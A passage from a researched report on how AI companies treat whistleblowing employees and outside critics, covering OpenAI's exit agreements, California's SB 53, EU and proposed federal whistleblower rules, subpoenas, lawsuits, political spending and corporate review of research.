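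Altman's signature on a long legal document does not prove that he had read every clause. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024, but its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed exit papers with similar language as late as 29 April, which is harder to excuse.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. CNBC (2024) reported that the company also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing clauses unless the obligation was mutual. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

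Mowshowitz welcomed the change but doubted that the message was legally binding, since nobody had signed a new agreement. He also noted that it did not change OpenAI's control over tender offers. The company partly addressed this concern in June 2024, when it said it would treat current and former employees alike in share sales.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had required employees to give up their right to SEC rewards for tips and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

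An SEC rule forbids companies and individuals from stopping anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies, including Monolith Resources, an energy company it fined $225,000 in 2023 over exit agreements that made people waive whistleblower rewards. It does not seem to have announced any action against OpenAI. The rule would help an AI employee only if the concern involved securities law, for instance because the company had misled its investors.

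### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

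The letter made four requests of AI companies. The table sets each beside the closest response known.

| Request | Closest known response |
|---|---|
| No agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and no interference with vested pay in return for it | OpenAI dropped its clause before the letter appeared. Anthropic promised in October 2024 that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns. |
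| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic set up an anonymous process for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Neither is known to lead to an independent organisation. |
| Freedom to raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation for concerns raised in good faith. Anthropic has tolerated public criticism from serving staff. |
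| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | None known |

The fourth request is the most demanding for a company, but the signers attached a condition to it. They accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then. No company seems to have agreed to that, presumably because the employee would decide whether the process was adequate and whether it had failed.

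### Who can report what under SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as meeting the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as meeting both thresholds. By December the law almost certainly covered other leading developers.

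Any employee of these companies can report a violation of the law, and SB 53 added new legal requirements. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially misleading statements about those risks. Employees who report their company for breaking its own published framework therefore have legal protection in California that they used to lack.

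SB 53 protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law only if they are "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition could cover everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be such an incident, or only the few people who study catastrophes. The Institute for Law & AI expects that courts may have to decide how broadly it applies.

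Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to find weaknesses in models by attacking them before release. An early version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill's sponsor later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

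The danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a "catastrophic risk". California Labor Code's *California § 1107* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of three things:

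- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude any cyberattack that a human directs, however large, and any product that harms hundreds of people one at a time, as a chatbot that encouraged self-harm might. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in might have struggled to show that the harm would reach the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI fears that employees will stay quiet because the likely harm of a new technology is hard to calculate.

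Under the law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, such a report may go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can "investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. The law does not define "federal authority," which may not include members of Congress. The list omits journalists, the public, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports. Employees may still report a violation of law to that office under an older statute.

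Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except that a report accusing an officer or director is not shared with that person. In a small safety team, managers may still guess who wrote a report, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from finding out.

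An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and seek a court order to stop it. A successful plaintiff can also recover legal fees, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *California SB 53*. The provision on proof may be the most useful. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This matters because in many contested dismissals the employee had both raised a concern and arguably broken a rule.

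The official penalty is small by comparison. California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large. Other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million.

A report may achieve nothing even when the law fully protects the person who makes it. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it does.

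### A report to an outside evaluator

Suppose a biosecurity tester works for a large developer in California. Her tests suggest that a new model could guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. Managers have followed the company's published framework and decided that the safeguards are good enough, so the company has broken no law. She disagrees, and describes her results to an outside evaluator working at the company. She could also take them to the Attorney General.

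| What SB 53 requires | If she tells the evaluator | If she tells the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| She is a covered employee | Probably met, since she assesses this kind of risk | The same |
| The danger counts | Met, if one release could seriously harm more than 50 people | The same |
| She has reasonable cause to believe it | Her test results support this | The same |
| The recipient is on the list | Not met | Met |
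| Outcome on the text | SB 53 does not protect the conversation | SB 53 forbids retaliation, and she can use its rule on proof |

Protection fails at the fourth step, however great the danger or strong her evidence. The law's ban on restrictive contracts does not help her either. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that companies may not adopt or enforce any contract or policy that stops employees from making the protected reports. A report to evaluators is not one of these, so a rule against it stays in force.

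The evaluator could pass her concern on to the Attorney General, but SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation, and a company might end their access. If she told both the evaluator and the Attorney General, the company could say it had dismissed her only for telling the evaluator. If she could then show that her report to the Attorney General contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her even without that report.

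Protection also depends on which official she tells. A report to the Office of Emergency Services would not qualify if the company had broken no law. If she trained models rather than testing them for danger, as Coxon did, she might not be covered even if she reported to the Attorney General. The October 2026 firings at OpenAI raised the same problem in practice, though nobody outside knows exactly what the researchers told METR.

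*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of SB 53, which it had opposed. California passed more AI laws that autumn, including a framework for independent AI audits (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), but SB 53's list of recipients does not seem to have changed. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June that could threaten state rules of this kind.

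### The European rules and the federal bill

The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with protection starting on 2 August 2026. The Directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. It also protects relatives who might face retaliation in their own jobs because of a report.

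In principle the report must still concern a breach of law. But the Directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Failing to address a serious danger may therefore be a breach in itself, so it is harder in Europe to assume that the company broke no law.

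Employees may report inside the company or to a public authority. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Employees may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, normally within three months, or if the danger is imminent. SB 53 has no provision for going public. None of these routes covers telling an evaluator in private, so the tester would have much the same problem in Paris. An employer that dismisses someone after a protected report must show that it had other grounds. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip but might find it hard to use European law against an American employer, because the Directive works through each member state's employment law.

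The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced a bill to fill part of the gap, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect reports of AI security weaknesses as well as violations. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, employees could make these reports to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and receive twice their lost pay.

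The bill would also protect warnings about lawful dangers if the threat to national security or to people's health or safety is "substantial and specific", with no casualty threshold. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that federal law has applied this standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. They add that the bill would stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. The tester could report to the Justice Department even if the likely harm were smaller than SB 53 requires, but LegisLetter's list of who can receive reports does not include evaluators.

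The bill was referred to committee in May 2025 and had not moved by June 2026, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written in support. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version seems to have become law by early December 2026.

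### Company policies and the case for secrecy

A company can protect more disclosures than the law requires, for example by allowing staff to report concerns to outside evaluators. Outsiders can check this only if the policy is public. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of the seven AI companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic had published some of its whistleblowing commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more powerful models. Both companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, under which they are expected to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year.

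A company's policy promise is weaker than a law because the company can rewrite it and usually judges its own compliance. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) uses the October firings to argue against relying on companies to hold themselves to their promises. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, but this objection does not depend on who was right about the firings.

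Companies defend confidentiality by arguing that competitors could copy what a departing researcher knows, and that some information, such as a method for bypassing a model's safeguards, is dangerous in itself. Both arguments justify some confidentiality, and the "Right to Warn" signers accepted that trade secrets need protection.

But neither argument justifies a ban on criticism, because a person can criticise a company without revealing secrets. The trade-secret argument also doesn't cover everything that companies usually keep confidential. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signers, separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation replicate a system, from other confidential matters such as internal discussions. A record of managers overruling a safety test would usually count as confidential but not as a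 trade secret. Some cases are harder to classify, such as an explanation of why a model has become difficult to monitor.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to report a danger that breaks no law.

The danger of leaks is a good reason to steer reports toward a few trusted recipients rather than the press, but a weaker reason to exclude evaluators. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the California agencies that receive these reports still need access to specialist expertise, and evaluators such as METR have some of it. The 2024 letter asked for "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise" to be among the recipients. An evaluator that the company has already given access under a confidentiality agreement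 would fit that description, and reporting to one discloses much less than reporting to a newspaper.

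## How companies have treated critics outside

Companies have rebutted outside critics in public, cut off their access to data, sued them, demanded their documents and spent money on elections. They cannot fire these critics or take away unvested shares, as they can with employees. Some of the best-documented targets studied social media rather than AI models, but the same methods would work against critics who study AI models.

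### Amazon and the audit of face analysis

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Timnit Gebru audited commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how they ran products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on a diverse set of faces and compared the errors by demographic group. That August, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The errors were worst for darker-skinned women.

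| Company | Darker-skinned women misclassified, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

In January 2019, Raji and Buolamwini published tests in which Amazon's software made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, disputed the results. He said they had used an outdated version and had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, rather than facial recognition, which police use to match one face with another. He also said Amazon told police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence.

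Wood was right that an error rate for guessing gender does not measure how often a system matches the wrong suspect. But Amazon also sold the gender feature, so the finding mattered whether or not police used it. That spring, at least 25 AI researchers, some at Google and Microsoft, defended the audit and asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to police.

Amazon updated the product anyway. Raji, Buolamwini, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues report in *Saving Face* (2020) that Amazon and Microsoft both released new versions after the audits, and that each company's smallest gaps between groups were in gender classification. They suspect that companies fix only the task an auditor has publicly tested. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely.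 The audit had helped make the case for suspending police use, but Amazon probably acted when it did because of the protests.

A rebuttal is the mildest of these responses, and companies need to be free to say that a study is wrong. Wood's criticism put pressure on two researchers with far fewer resources than Amazon, but they could still reply and keep testing.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

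In 2021, Facebook stopped a group at New York University from collecting data. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy worked on the Ad Observatory, which tracked political advertising. Its volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the targeted adverts in their feeds into a research database. The project said it collected no personal information, according to Verdict. Facebook had sent the two researchers a cease-and-desist letter shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Flux (2021) reported.

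On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the NYU researchers' personal accounts and their project's pages and apps. It also cut off their access to the software that supplies Facebook data to outside services, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). Edelson said this happened hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the Capitol. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who had been getting data through the project also lost access to it.

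Facebook said the project had used "unauthorized means" to collect data, Washington Square News reported in *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021). Facebook cited users' privacy and an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The company had some reason to be cautious, since the order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge.

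But the FTC rejected Facebook's justification. Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that he was "disappointed" (Euronews, 2021). NYU Tandon's *FTC rejects Facebook’s justification for cutting off researchers as ‘inaccurate’* describes how Levine corrected the company's account of the order. He also complained that Facebook had given the agency no advance notice, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre whose lawyers represented Edelson and McCoy.

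Without the FTC order, Facebook could still rely on its terms of service, which did forbid scraping (automated data collection), but Facebook wrote those terms. A platform that bans independent collection and offers researchers an archive it chose can control what they learn about it.

### X's lawsuit against a research group

Elon Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, also invoked its terms of service against a critic, but did so in court. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, had published reports accusing X of leaving hate speech and misinformation online. X sued in July 2023, accusing the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

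X alleged that CCDH had broken its contract with X by scraping posts and had violated an anti-hacking law. It did not sue for defamation, which would have put the truth of CCDH's reports at issue. The harm X complained of came mostly from what CCDH had published, though a company can have good reasons to stop scraping. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other groups told the court that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism.

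A federal judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the suit, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024), on 25 March 2024 and wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". Gurakar, in a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had sided with CCDH, called the decision a win for the accountability of social media companies. X appealed, and the foundation filed another brief, which Nayar describes. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026.

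A critic who wins in California can still be sued elsewhere. X is also suing Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, for defamation in Ireland. A California judge had blocked that case, but an appeal court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and for years a nonprofit board controlled its commercial arm. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. In April 2025 former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block a plan to restructure the company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, they argued that the plan would take control from a board with a legal duty to OpenAI's charitable mission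 and give it to one that also answered to shareholders. In May OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, but critics still wanted to know how much power and money it would keep.

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a competitor, was suing to stop the restructuring. OpenAI used that lawsuit to demand documents from its other critics through subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence that a party to a lawsuit can send to people outside it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits said they had received one.

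Encode, which had three full-time employees, had worked on California's SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. One evening in August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reprints all nine of OpenAI's requests. Most concerned Musk, his bid for OpenAI, or possible coordination with Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute. Three went well beyond that:

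- the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with dates and amounts;
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, or any change to it;
- all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X. He said it raised "legitimate questions" when a safety group whose funding was not fully public sided with Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He called subpoenas a routine step and said lawyers ask for "all" documents because they expect to negotiate the request down. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. But *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that during the negotiations the company had urged California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements,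 which Calvin thought could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements.

Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Encode objected to the demand and handed over nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate people trying to regulate it.

The Midas Project is a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston. It had taken no part in the lawsuit but had organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed. OpenAI wanted documents from the group that included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". He told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that his group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before.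 Kwon replied that Midas was newly formed and had campaigned for the outcome Musk wanted.

OpenAI's suspicion had some basis in some cases. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and a defendant may fairly ask who is paying for a campaign against it. But Kwon's reasoning about Midas would apply to anyone who opposed the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation, which also received OpenAI's demands, says it had told the company months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI also didn't need every document about a state safety bill to find out about Musk's funding. The demands were much broader than their stated purpose required, which is the best evidence that OpenAI also wanted to learn about its critics' plans or to make campaigning expensive.

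Encode found lawyers to handle its dispute with OpenAI for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston could not get legal insurance after his dispute with the company, and at least one insurer told him the dispute was the reason. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

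The clearest public objection from inside OpenAI came from Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment. He wrote that he had to say "this doesn't seem great", at "possibly a risk to my whole career". He thought Musk really was out to get the company, but said OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam stayed at OpenAI until the following summer, and nobody has publicly connected his departure with the post. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates* reports one AI safety leader's view that OpenAI's policy staff and its researchers were drifting apart.

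No court seems to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to comply. In August 2025 a judge in the Musk case said the court was reconsidering an earlier permission, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The order covered only some of the subjects in the subpoenas. By October Kwon described evidence collection as closed, with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

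OpenAI completed its restructuring that month, after the two attorneys general obtained some commitments on safety and nonprofit control. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the subpoenas were still unsettling nonprofit leaders months later.

### Money against the backers of safety laws

In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The network supports light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It threatened to run adverts against candidates whose policies "stifle innovation", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation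 super PACs lose their fear factor*.

Its first big target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and was running for Congress. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards. Public First backed Bores heavily.

| Race in 2026 | Money from AI groups | Result |
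|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $8 million from Leading the Future against Bores; $15 million from Public First for him | Bores came second to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Over $4 million for the Republican Darline Graham, from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout won the primary but lost the general election |
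| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

The figures come mainly from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Counts of the New York spending differ. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts support for Bores at $19 million because it includes other pro-safety groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports $21.3 million from the two main networks, counting spending both for and against Bores.

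Leading the Future wanted Bores defeated in New York, and he was, but the winner, Lasher, had pledged to pursue much the same AI regulation. On election night Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had been the favourite anyway, with $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the group's adverts may have made no difference.

The network's strategist, Zac Moffatt, defended its spending to Fox News as support for candidates who understand "the need for a national regulatory framework". The network claimed primary victories in several states. Most of its later money went to safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 congressional races, and in October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

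Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that besides helping to win seats, such spending warns other politicians what will happen if they regulate AI without the industry's input. Calvin, an opponent of Leading the Future, told Politico that the group had begun as "a genuinely frightening force" but that politicians no longer seemed afraid of it. The election results support him, but they would not reveal whether a legislator had quietly dropped a bill in 2025.

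### The charge of spreading fear

Some of the same people accuse safety advocates of frightening the public to win rules that benefit the advocates. Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that sincere campaigners for AI regulation serve as cover for "bootleggers", companies that would profit from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for the wave of state AI laws.

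The charge has some basis. Anthropic supported SB 53 and pays for political advocacy, and it benefits if customers see it as the responsible company. It also has links to nonprofits, since Jaan Tallinn, who led its first large funding round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large developers, including Anthropic, which makes it unlikely to be a way to crush start-ups. The charge is even weaker against outside critics such as Johnston, who have no product to protect. The dangers could also be real even if the charge were true. Sacks and Andreessen have interests of their own, and Andreessen's firm invests in the companies that would have to comply.

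### Bounties, safe harbours and audits that worked

Companies have also used outside criticism to find faults in their products. When users complained in 2020 that Twitter's automatic cropping of photographs favoured white faces, its researchers tested the algorithm and confirmed a bias. *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that Twitter stopped using it for most image previews. In 2021 Twitter's ethics staff, led by Rumman Chowdhury, released the cropping code and paid outsiders who found further harms, in a contest they called an "algorithmic bias bounty". *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) lists the contest among its references. Giving up the feature cost Twitter little because it earned nothing directly. The company cut the ethics team in 2022.

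AI developers have adopted bounties mainly for security. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to outsiders who found a general method of defeating its models' safeguards. It has also evaluated its models with Cybench, an outside test of hacking ability that won a prize from the Center for AI Safety. Such arrangements are valuable, but the company usually chooses the question, and no one offers a bounty for evidence that a business model is harmful.

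Researchers who choose their own questions risk the same treatment as Edelson and McCoy. To test a model's safeguards, a researcher often has to ask for forbidden material, which breaks the terms of service and looks like misuse. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed a "safe harbour" in which companies would promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to provide a fair way to appeal.

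The second promise matters more in practice, because a company can close an account in minutes without going to court. It is also harder to make, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, so that companies would not choose their own critics. A safe harbour would cover researchers whom no company would invite to test its models, but it would protect only tests that any customer could run, so they would still have much less access than METR gets from the companies it evaluates.

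### Why companies use different tools on critics

Most of these critics suffered less than the staff who lost their jobs, such as Gebru, who lost her salary and her team in a day. Edelson, McCoy, Calvin and Johnston all kept working in their fields, and Raji and Buolamwini became better known. For a very small organisation, though, a lawsuit or a broad subpoena can be as serious as dismissal is for one person. Johnston's trouble with insurers could have threatened his organisation if another company had sued him.

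Companies are harsher to staff than to outside critics, partly because at-will employment makes staff easy to fire. A company that sues a critic has to state a claim and let a judge examine it. In X's case, the judge concluded that the real purpose was punishment. OpenAI had to put its requests to Encode in writing, so anyone can compare them with Kwon's explanation, but nobody can check its evidence against Korbak in the same way.

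Employees and outside critics also threaten companies in different ways. An employee can reveal internal facts or delay a launch, and a company can end that employee's access at once by firing them. An outside critic's power comes from data, allies, donors and laws. Facebook cut off access to data, OpenAI asked for lists of allies and donors, and Leading the Future targeted legislators who wrote laws. The comparison probably understates how much critics give up, because no case is recorded when a researcher avoids a platform for fear of losing an account or a charity stays out of a campaign for fear of legal action.

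## Who approves and who pays for the research

Outside critics rely heavily on the research companies publish about themselves, because only a company can see in full how people use its products. Lawyers, communications staff and managers often read this research before it comes out. Some academics who might check it have ties to the same companies. A leaked draft can show exactly what a reviewer changed, but the effect of funding is much harder to see.

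### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

Companies have ordinary reasons to review a paper before publication, such as catching trade secrets, and Google had long done so. In 2020 it added a second review for sensitive topics. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, describes the procedure based on internal webpages and interviews with staff.

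Researchers now had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. These included bias in Google's services, facial analysis, content recommendation systems, China, insurance, religion and the oil industry. The finished draft still went through the standard review, and a senior manager could step in shortly before publication.

The early consultation probably matters most and leaves the least evidence. A researcher who learns at the outset that a subject will cause trouble may choose another one, so there is no draft to leak.

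Reuters found three papers that changed on their way through:

- A draft on recommendation systems raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. A manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding "the real challenges". The authors removed every reference to Google products, including YouTube, and the published paper said such systems can promote accurate information and fairness.
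- A paper on understanding foreign languages softened a remark about mistakes by Google Translate.
- A paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the authors cut a passage on how this might break copyright and European privacy law, and Google let them publish the rest.

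The third paper kept its embarrassing result. Only its legal argument was cut, and a company lawyer could defend that. The change to the first paper is more serious because it would have given readers a different view of the technology.

Google declined to comment to Reuters. It had written on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational or legal issues. Jeff Dean, the head of research, said Google supported AI ethics scholarship, had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, and was improving its reviews because too many checks could become "cumbersome". Reuters could not establish whether the paper behind Gebru's departure had gone through the new procedure.

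### Embargoes at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Authors needed several approvals, and managers could hold back a "strategic" paper on generative AI for up to six months.

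The embargo is fairly easy to justify commercially. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Márquez reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that one current researcher could not imagine Google releasing that paper now.

But some of the blocking had little to do with protecting inventions. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays claims that managers stopped papers that made Google's Gemini models look worse than competitors' models, as well as papers on vulnerabilities in rival systems, which they feared would seem "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI's models among those rivals. Customers of both companies would want to know about such weaknesses. It can be right to delay publication while the other developer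 fixes a fault, but wanting to appear friendly is a poor reason to delay.

DeepMind replied that it still shares a great deal of research and acknowledged that its policy had changed. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer". Researchers use papers to prove their ability to their next employer, so strict review also makes it harder for them to leave.

### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to a WIRED report summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing findings about lost jobs and preferred favourable ones, such as an estimate that AI saves its users 40 to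 60 minutes a day. At least one other member of the team left.

OpenAI denied suppressing anything and said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. After Cunningham left, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He added that OpenAI releases AI as well as studying it, so people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". That could mean that researchers should propose remedies along with bad news, or that they should hold bad news until a remedy is ready.

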